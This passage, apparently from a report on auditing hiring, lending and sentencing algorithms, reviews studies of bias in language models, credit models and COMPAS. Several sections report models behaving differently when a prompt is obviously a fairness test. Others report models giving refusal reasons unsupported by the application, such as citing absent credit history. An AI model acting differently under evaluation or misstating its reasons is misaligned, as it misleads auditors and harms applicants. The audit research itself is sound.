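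Anzenberg and colleagues also compared the language models with Match Score, a hiring model made by the vendor Eightfold. Match Score's lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957, compared with 0.640 to 0.809 for the language models, and it predicted more accurately which applicants would succeed. All four researchers work for Eightfold, so they have a direct interest in this result.

The data also came from Eightfold. In the data, an applicant counts as successful if, for example, the employer offered an on-site interview or a job. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they made those choices, its predictions would look more accurate than they are. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the language models' lower ratios to bias within the models, but they pooled applicants across jobs, which can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Some of the groups were also small.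 GPT-4o's lowest ratio by race, 0.774 for Native American applicants, has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true figure could be above the four-fifths threshold.

### The order of the candidates

When a model sees several candidates at once, their order can matter more than their sex. In Rozado's experiment, 22 models chose between a man and a woman. They chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of them significantly favoured the first position. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time overall, which implies about 70% when she was listed first and 43% when she was listed second. An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the models preferred men.

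Rozado avoided this mistake by listing each sex first equally often. Deployers also need to deal with the effect of order, because a tool that receives candidates alphabetically could favour people whose surnames begin with A. Shuffling the candidates would spread the advantage randomly, and running each comparison in both orders would show which choices depend on the order.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller effect when models ranked four candidates. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest gap by race or sex in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data were too imprecise to show that order mattered more than race or sex, but an auditor who ignored order could easily report a demographic gap that came from the order alone.

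### Whether models recognise the test

A model may respond differently from normal when a prompt is obviously a fairness test, such as one with four identical applications under different names. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. When Lukk disguised the comparison by also varying the claimants' circumstances, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of cases. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

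This suggests that simple matched tests understate bias, but part of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of the models' gaps regardless of their direction. That average rises whenever the amounts vary more, even if race has no effect, and amounts that are split equally don't vary.

Vohra and Ravikiran built a test that can measure this noise. Each of their disguised bundles contained four applications of differing quality, each with a name that signalled a different race. Across the bundles, every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so differences in quality and order cancelled out in the average ranks. In placebo bundles, the applications varied in the same way but all four names came from the same group, so any "racial" gap could only be due to chance.

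They compared these with undisguised bundles of applications that were identical except for either the race signalled by the names or a trivial detail such as a hobby. In a separate session, they showed each model its own request and asked what the request was for.

| What differed between the four applications | Rankings that were all ties | Called a fairness test when choosing from a list | Called a fairness test in the model's own words |
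|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so a tie isn't evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the right ranking for otherwise identical applications. But because the models tied such applications, the undisguised rankings could not have revealed any bias, whether or not the models recognised the test.

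The recognition rates depended heavily on how Vohra and Ravikiran asked. The models chose "fairness test" from a list of options for 74% of the placebo bundles, which didn't compare groups. The models described only 2% of the disguised bundles as fairness tests when they answered in their own words, so the disguise probably worked. Neither figure shows what happened inside the models when they ranked the applications.

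### A null result in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to find out whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent their 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in bundles of four. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. Making these four comparisons in each domain and format gave 36 planned contrasts, and none was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants didn't reverse between ratings and rankings.

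The ratings are weak evidence of a small advantage for Black applicants. The advantage was 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of what Lukk found, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. The hiring advantage might be even smaller in practice. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason before answering, those models' average gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

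The researchers also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out gaps as large as those Lukk had found. For ratings, the limit was 0.090 points. The hiring ratings narrowly passed, and the intervals for lending and triage ratings also fell within the limit. For rankings, the limit was 0.067 positions.

The hiring rankings failed the test at first. With 150 disguised bundles, the data could rule out only gaps larger than 0.174 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 bundles, which lowered the bound to 0.052, and the rankings passed. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. This decision makes the second result less convincing than a planned one, because an auditor who keeps adding data until a test passes will sometimes clear a biased tool. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as Lukk's.

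The researchers also checked their method with planted disparities, which are known biases that an auditor inserts to see whether the analysis finds them. They inserted four sizes into the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

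The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but the analysis couldn't distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero. It would have detected a large bias in the triage rankings, but might have missed one as small as Lukk's.

Finally, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's aid requests to their own five models. The gaps were in the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore be specific to charitable aid, or it may depend on forcing models to rank without ties, which they didn't test.

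None of this shows that a product an employer or lender might buy is unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 synthetic profiles in each domain, signalled identity only through names, and turned off reasoning where they could. Their prompts were a few sentences long and left out the company descriptions and selection targets that produced large gaps for Karvonen and Marks. An employer that runs Claude Sonnet 5 with its own criteria and careers page would be using a configuration that Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test.

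### What a credible null result must show

A finding of no bias is useful only if the test could have detected bias. The models must therefore recognize the signals of an applicant's identity, which auditors can check by asking them to infer each applicant's race and sex, as Gaebler and colleagues did. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure this, and acknowledge that weak recognition of the names could have reduced the gaps they found. They planted disparities in the rankings after the models had read the names, so those disparities can't show whether the models recognized the names.

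The applications also need to include borderline cases. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black applicants were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. This looks extremely precise for a test with 12 profiles, probably because each profile almost always received the same answer whatever the name, so few were close enough to the cut-off for a small bias to change the decision. *Minimal But Conditional* used a positive control to confirm that its models could tell strong candidates from weak ones. This is a useful first step, but an auditor should also report how many applications fell near the cut-off.

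The equivalence limit should reflect the harm a gap would do to applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran chose theirs to test Lukk's finding, which suited their purpose, but a gap of 0.09 rating points has no fixed effect on a job applicant's chances. An employer could instead require the whole interval for the difference in interview rates to lie within one percentage point. It could also plant a disparity of that size to confirm that the analysis can find it.

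A null result applies only to the configuration tested. An employer that has tested a model on scoring applicants one at a time, but also uses it to choose between two finalists, needs to test that task too, with the candidates in both orders.

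## What does an audit of a lending model need?

Lenders eventually learn whether their borrowers repay, so an auditor can check a credit model's predictions as well as its decisions. But most US lenders don't know their applicants' race, and no lender sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lenders also set interest rates and credit limits, so a model can disadvantage a group even if it approves the same share of applicants from every group.

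### Inferring race from names and addresses

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask for it on credit cards, car loans, personal loans or student loans. Auditors usually estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures: how common a surname is in each racial group, and the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula, which amounts to:

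$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{surname} \mid \text{race}) \times P(\text{race} \mid \text{area})$$

Suppose 6 in 10,000 Black Americans and 2 in 10,000 white Americans have a certain surname, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is 30% Black and 70% white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.8/(1.8 + 1.4), or 56%. In an area that is 10% Black and 90% white, the probability would be 25%.

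The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives several reasons why they may be related. For example, relatives often live near each other. Indian and Chinese Americans, who both count as Asian, also have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

BISG is still fairly accurate overall. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another method of inferring race, cites an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters. But an accurate method can badly distort a measured gap. Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor's method labels 40% of the Black applicants as white and 5% of the white applicants as Black, so it is right 88% of the time:

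| | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 120 | 40 | 104 | 65% |
| Labelled white | 80 | 760 | 656 | 78% |

The measured gap is 13 points instead of 20. The measured ratio is 0.83, so the lender passes a four-fifths test it should have failed.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap. BISG is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas, and they may have higher incomes. If the lender approved 75% of the 80 mislabelled Black applicants and 50% of the other 120, the true approval rate for Black applicants would still be 60%, but the measured gap would be 22 points. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

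An auditor can avoid labels by using the probabilities as weights, so that an applicant with a 56% chance of being Black counts as 0.56 of a Black applicant. However, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimates are still biased unless race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. An auditor can't safely assume that, because it rules out much of the discrimination the audit is meant to find. It is better to test the method on mortgage applicants, whose race is on record, and to publish the likely error alongside the estimated gap.

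### Applicants the lender refused

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that the usual measures of accuracy are unreliable once a model is in use, because repayment can take years to observe and can't be observed for refused applicants.

Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 Black applicants, and 18 of the 300 default. The default rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the other 700 would have defaulted, to 71.8%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor can't rule them out from the repayment records alone.

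The missing outcomes can also lead a new model to repeat a lender's old mistake. If a lender has always refused people with short credit histories, its data contain few examples of such people repaying, and a model trained on those data may go on overestimating their risk. The model could still look accurate in an audit, because the auditor can only test it on approved borrowers.

Lending to a random sample of flagged applicants is the most reliable remedy. With 200 such loans in a group, an auditor could estimate a default rate of about 15% to within five percentage points. At that rate, about 30 loans per group would default, so the lender might make these loans smaller.

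Other remedies are cheaper but provide less information. Credit records may show whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although the people those lenders accepted were probably safer than the rest. If the lender used to have a looser cut-off, its old loans show whether some people it would now refuse repaid, at least under the economic conditions of the time.

An auditor can also compare borrowers who were only just approved. If Black borrowers just above the cut-off default less often than white borrowers with similar scores, the model is probably too strict with Black applicants near that point. The auditor can learn little from this comparison about applicants far below the cut-off.

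### Interest rates and credit limits

An audit of a lending model needs to measure what borrowers pay as well as who is approved, because a tool can narrow the gap in approvals while widening the gap in cost. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in access to mortgages but slightly larger gaps in cost.

Interest rates and credit limits are amounts, so an impact ratio doesn't suit them. Auditors often use the standardised mean difference instead, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation across all borrowers. If Black borrowers pay 18% on average, white borrowers pay 16.5%, and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, the result is 0.25.

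Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's audit of an online lending platform, treats a difference in interest rates as large enough to investigate only if it exceeds 0.30. The gap in the example would not exceed that threshold, even though a Black borrower would pay about $150 more in the first year on a $10,000 loan. Auditors should therefore also report the difference in dollars.

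Average rates can also mislead when a lender starts approving more people. Suppose 400 Black borrowers pay an average of 15%, and a new model approves another 100 at 25%. The average rises to 17%, even though none of the original 400 pays more. Relman Colfax avoided this by comparing rates only among applicants approved by both the old and new models. That comparison leaves out the newly approved borrowers, so an auditor should report their rates separately.

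### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Before looking for a better model, an auditor has to decide whether to adjust the gap for differences in credit risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Some of that remaining gap reflected risk factors the researchers couldn't observe directly.

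An adjusted gap helps show whether a lender treats similar applicants differently. Relman Colfax used the unadjusted gap because even a legitimate measure of risk may have a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily less discriminatory. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistics with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and in a simulated credit market the switch widened the differences in interest rates between groups. The researchers attributed this mainly to the newer models' greater flexibility in relating borrowers' characteristics to default, and less to their ability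 to infer race, so removing proxies for race would not have closed most of the gap.

Developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but approve different people. Two models may differ only in their random starting point, or one may rely on an applicant's education where another relies on job history. An auditor can train hundreds of versions with different inputs and settings, then measure each one's accuracy and disparity on data it wasn't trained on. After discarding every model that another beats on both measures, the auditor can see how much each loss of accuracy reduces the disparity. For example, switching to a slightly less accurate model might cost the lender 0.2% of its profit and raise the impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.86, which is far easier to justify than a further switch that costs 3% and raises the ratio only to 0.88.

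### Upstart and the price of accuracy

The law firm Relman Colfax carried out this kind of search at Upstart, a platform whose models approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. The models use information about borrowers' education, and in 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that this made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the finding, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

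The monitor found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for starting a search. It had to rely on estimates of race, and considered those for Native American applicants too unreliable to use. It then varied the model's inputs and settings, ruled out alternatives that would create serious disparities for other groups, and focused on two candidates:

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
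|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in banks' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both candidate models raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. Relman Colfax withheld the exact ratios as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate how much fairness improved for each point of accuracy given up.

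The profit figures are also uncertain. They are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions were correct, but the monitor found signs that the model overestimated defaults. The monitor had no repayment data on applicants Upstart had refused, so it couldn't count the profit from lending to those who would have repaid.

The loss also depends on how accuracy is measured. Upstart's error measure covered both default and early repayment, which costs investors interest. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying defaulters. Model 4 missed more defaulters, but a smaller share of the people it flagged would have repaid.

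Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error was acceptable. Relman Colfax calculated how much the existing model's average error would typically vary between sets of test data, about 10 points either way. It would accept any alternative whose average error was within that range, reasoning that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the existing model. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not. Upstart instead measured the difference in error between the existing model and an alternative on the same data, and tested whether that difference was real.

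An example shows why the two methods conflict. Suppose the existing model's error on five samples is 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530, which gives an average of 500 and a standard error of 10. An alternative that is 5 points worse on every sample would average 505, which is within the monitor's range of 490 to 510. But Upstart's method would clearly show that the alternative is consistently worse.

Upstart's method is better at detecting a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss matters. The monitor's range is also a poor guide to that, because it would shrink to about 5 points with 15 samples instead of 5, even though a given error would cost investors just as much. A limit based on lost profit or extra defaults would be more defensible than either.

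The monitor offered some evidence that small differences fade in practice. In a separate experiment, an alternative model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from 2014 to 2018 was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the researchers had used the later loans to choose the model's inputs, so this wasn't a fully independent test.

The parties never settled the dispute. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor warned that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to match the existing model's performance exactly, because developers have tuned that model to do well on the chosen measure. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but planned to use its newest search technique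 for disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. The report's legal analysis predates the 2026 change to Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination.

Upstart also replaced its model before the monitor had finished testing, so the monitor couldn't recommend using Model 2. A lender that often updates its models needs to make the search part of every update.

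### How far a search can go

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives exist in nearly all cases and that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them. Mathematical work by Laufer and colleagues partly supports this. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, with the second share weighted to reflect the cost of a default.

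The earlier lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 50% would default in group A and 30% in group B. A perfect predictor would approve 500 people in group A and 700 in group B. The way to equalise those numbers with the least loss of usefulness is to refuse 200 good borrowers in group B, which leaves 1,000 of the 1,200 good borrowers with loans. With equal weights, that rule has a usefulness of 0.83. The lender's actual tool approves 73% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters, so its usefulness is only 0.33. In principle, then, there is plenty of room for a rule that is at least as useful as the tool and approves both groups at the same rate.

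That calculation uses everyone's true outcome, which no lender has. A real model may not be able to identify the right people, so the lender can't conclude that a practical alternative exists. But the calculation does show that unequal default rates alone are a weak excuse for a disparity, unless the model is already extremely accurate.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that a lender with full information about the population could efficiently get very close to it. A lender can't reasonably refuse to search just because it might miss the best model by a small margin.

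A bigger practical difficulty is that an alternative model may look good only on the data used to find it. A rule that memorised which past borrowers repaid would match the old records perfectly but would not help predict whether new applicants will repay. The auditor therefore needs one set of data to train the models, another to choose between them and a third to test the chosen model.

Laufer and colleagues tried this with simple models on two public data sets. They chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates from up to 100 versions of a model. For census income, the chosen version's gap on new data was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average version's. Accuracy, measured by their usefulness score, improved slightly for one type of model and fell for the others. The search had no significant effect on a much smaller set of German credit records, where the initial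 gap was tiny.

Even on the census data, the chosen version had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 73% of the time. If a lender tested and rejected a model that later proved fairer, an auditor shouldn't assume bad faith.

### Language models as loan officers

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of language models on loan decisions. The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications, made 6,000 versions with different races and credit scores, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially for riskier loans. When the researchers told the model to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals almost disappeared.

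A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), found the same kinds of disparity in several generations of models. It also signalled race through names and locations. Simple changes to the prompt still reduced the gaps. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found racial gaps in several open models, but noted that lenders don't normally let a language model decide on loans directly.

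More recent results are less consistent. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in lending decisions by five models released later. But *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in some small open models when the prompt described the neighbourhood's racial make-up instead of the applicant's race.

Researchers took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each. This version kept the applicant's finances but substituted the minority share and relative income of a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white areas. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions.

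Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, across 15 combinations of state and racial group:

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Make fair decisions that comply with credit law | not reported | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood's demographics | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 3.8 |

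An instruction that works for one model can therefore backfire with another, so lenders have to test instructions on their own systems. But the gaps may be a different size at real lenders. The prompts left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also used a chat format that most of the models weren't trained on, and explicitly included the area's minority share. A lender could delete that field, although an address might still convey some of that information.

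### Reasons for refusal

US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, so that people can correct errors or improve their chances next time. With a traditional scorecard, a lender can calculate which factors lowered an applicant's score the most. A language model writes its reasons as text, and these may not match what drove the decision, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

Agarwal and colleagues asked their models to choose from the nine standard reasons that mortgage lenders report. Some of the answers had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited it in 52.6% of refusals for Black areas of Georgia and 45.9% of refusals for the same applicants in white areas.

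The researchers compared reasons only when a model had refused both versions of an application, so an audit of decisions would have missed these differences. Mistral-7B, which had shown almost no gap in refusals, gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic areas of New York and 7.7% for the matched white areas. "Other" gives applicants little to act on, and it was significantly more frequent for minority areas in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number rose to 35 when the prompt asked for fair and lawful decisions.

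The models' reasons also differed from those of the lenders that had originally refused the loans. The average overlap, which is the number of shared reasons divided by the total number of distinct reasons given by either, was between 0.21 and 0.40. The models may have refused people on different grounds from the lenders, so this difference doesn't prove that their stated reasons were inaccurate.

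An auditor should first check each stated reason for a decision against the application, then change the cited factor and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and the stated reason is too much debt. If halving the debt doesn't lead to approval but raising only the deposit does, the applicant could spend years fixing the wrong problem.

Some applicants have two serious weaknesses, and correcting only one won't get them approved. The auditor can change both, or measure how far each change moves the model towards approval. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* used a measure of this kind, the model's decision margin, alongside its approve-or-deny answers. The auditor should also change factors that the model didn't cite, including the neighbourhood, in case one of them was the real reason.

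### What Massachusetts faulted at Earnest

Lenders can give inaccurate reasons for refusing applicants even without using a language model. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). According to the allegations in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who refused an application had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu didn't include every educational factor in Earnest's models, so employees sometimes picked a different reason. When Earnest automated the process, the software sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and employees had to supply one without knowing why the model had refused the applicant.

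The office also objected to the models themselves. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, the company automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before assessing whether they could repay. The office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained one partly to reproduce earlier decisions that the office considered arbitrary.

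Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to stop using the college default rate and the green-card rule, and to test its models and automatic refusal rules every year. It must also keep each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, along with the repayment history of any loan. These records would give an auditor most of the data needed to check the models. For refusals, Earnest must use interpretable models and be able to verify every reason it gives in its notices.

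## What does an audit of a sentencing tool need?

Lenders know which borrowers missed their payments, but courts have no comparable record of who commits another crime. Developers therefore build and test sentencing tools on rearrests, which depend on the police as well as on the offender. An auditor also has to check that a tool suits sentencing. The best-known one, COMPAS, came from another part of the justice system.

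### What COMPAS predicts

Northpointe, now called equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment, as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin explains in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The software uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score, from 1 to 10, the risk of reoffending before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. It separately assesses needs such as housing and drug treatment.

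The scores are based on comparisons with people who have similar histories, and can look odd in a particular case. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. Someone facing a serious charge can also score low. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) points out that the general and violence scores ignore the current charge, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes received a 1, the lowest possible score.

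### ProPublica's analysis

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS scores for racial bias, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Its journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. They searched court records for new arrests, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

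ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of rearrest within two years. Its error analysis covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No rearrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No rearrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
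| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scorers with a rearrest | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as a prediction of rearrest, they were three times as likely to have such a score. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later rearrest, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

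Northpointe replied with a measure like the one in the table's last row. A medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for either group, so in the company's view it meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's data support this. They also show that low scores did not overstate the risk for Black defendants, since 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores.

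Both sides' calculations were therefore correct. The recorded rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and no realistic tool could have satisfied both tests with a difference that large. The gap in false positives doesn't by itself show that Northpointe built the tool badly.

The dispute over race also drew attention away from how weak the predictions were. If one defendant is later rearrested and another isn't, a useful score should usually be higher for the first. Using the full 10-point scale, ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked such pairs correctly 66% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe describes as satisfactory. Only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime were later arrested for one.

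### Errors in the Broward data

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* states that part of its analysis included only people with two years of data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the journalists did not apply this rule consistently. Their records ended on 1 April 2016, so they should have dropped everyone assessed after 1 April 2014. They dropped those with no new arrest but kept 998 people who had one. Removing these 998 people lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

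The mistake barely affects ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. Barenstein found that the false negative rate hardly changed either. Predictive values do change, because they depend on the base rate, and this makes COMPAS's medium and high scores look less accurate. If both error rates stayed the same, the share of all medium and high scorers with a new arrest would fall from 61% to about 52%.

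Many researchers who used the data to test new definitions of fairness repeated the error. An auditor should rebuild the sample from the original records and check that people with and without a new arrest were followed for the same length of time.

ProPublica also matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Such errors matter more if they are more common in one group, for instance because many of its members share a few surnames. Much of the dispute was only about Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data and reported a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. It warns that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities.

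### Simple models and untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS was worth using. They recruited 400 people online and showed them short descriptions of real Broward defendants, including each one's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants were 62% accurate in predicting who would reoffend, against 65% for COMPAS, and the software's predictions were no fairer by race than theirs. A simple formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) lists those inputs as age and the number of previous convictions.

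Dressel and Farid contrasted those two inputs with the 137 items in COMPAS. The company equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern an offender's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the score predicted no better than two facts from a court file.

The comparison with people has held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely learn, and about half the defendants had reoffended. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, where only 11% of defendants had a new arrest, COMPAS was 89% accurate. Participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it, because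 they greatly overestimated the risk.

A tool that predicted no violence from anyone would match the 89%, so it is better to compare people and tools by how they rank offenders by risk. Using another set of records, Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions, including work history and drug use, but no feedback. The half of offenders whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by a commercial tool called the LSI-R, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model.

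These participants weren't judges, so the experiments can't show whether judges need such tools, but they give an auditor a useful benchmark. If a secret formula predicts no more accurately than age and previous convictions on local data, a court gains little from it and can't explain the score.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Skewed arrest records are a problem for a simple formula as well as for COMPAS. Uneven policing can skew these records, which can make a fair tool look biased or allow a biased tool to pass a calibration test.

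Take the same two groups as in that example. In each, 400 of 1,000 people reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 50% in the other. This time, a developer builds a tool that predicts arrests:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| People with a high score | 600 | 200 |
| High scorers with a rearrest | 240 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
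| Low scorers with a rearrest | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| High scorers who reoffend | 320 (53%) | 160 (80%) |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 80 of 400 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated when judged by arrests. In both groups, a high score means a 40% risk of arrest and a low score means a 15% risk. But the tool gives three times as many high scores to the heavily policed group as to the other, although the two groups offend equally often. Of the 600 people in each group who never reoffend, 280 have a high score in the heavily policed group and 40 in the other.

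An auditor who compared recorded error rates would find a gap between the groups. The vendor could reply, as Northpointe did, that the groups have different base rates, here 30% and 20%. The auditor can't tell from the arrest data whether that difference comes from crime or from policing.

Criminal history, the main input to most of these tools, has the same weakness. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016) examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to plan supervision. It attributed 66% of the gap between Black and white offenders' scores to criminal history, and concluded that criminal history was not a proxy for race because it helped explain the difference in later arrests. But if police arrest one group more readily, they inflate both that group's past record and its later arrests. Criminal history will then predict later arrests well in both groups,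 whether or not it reflects how much crime they commit.

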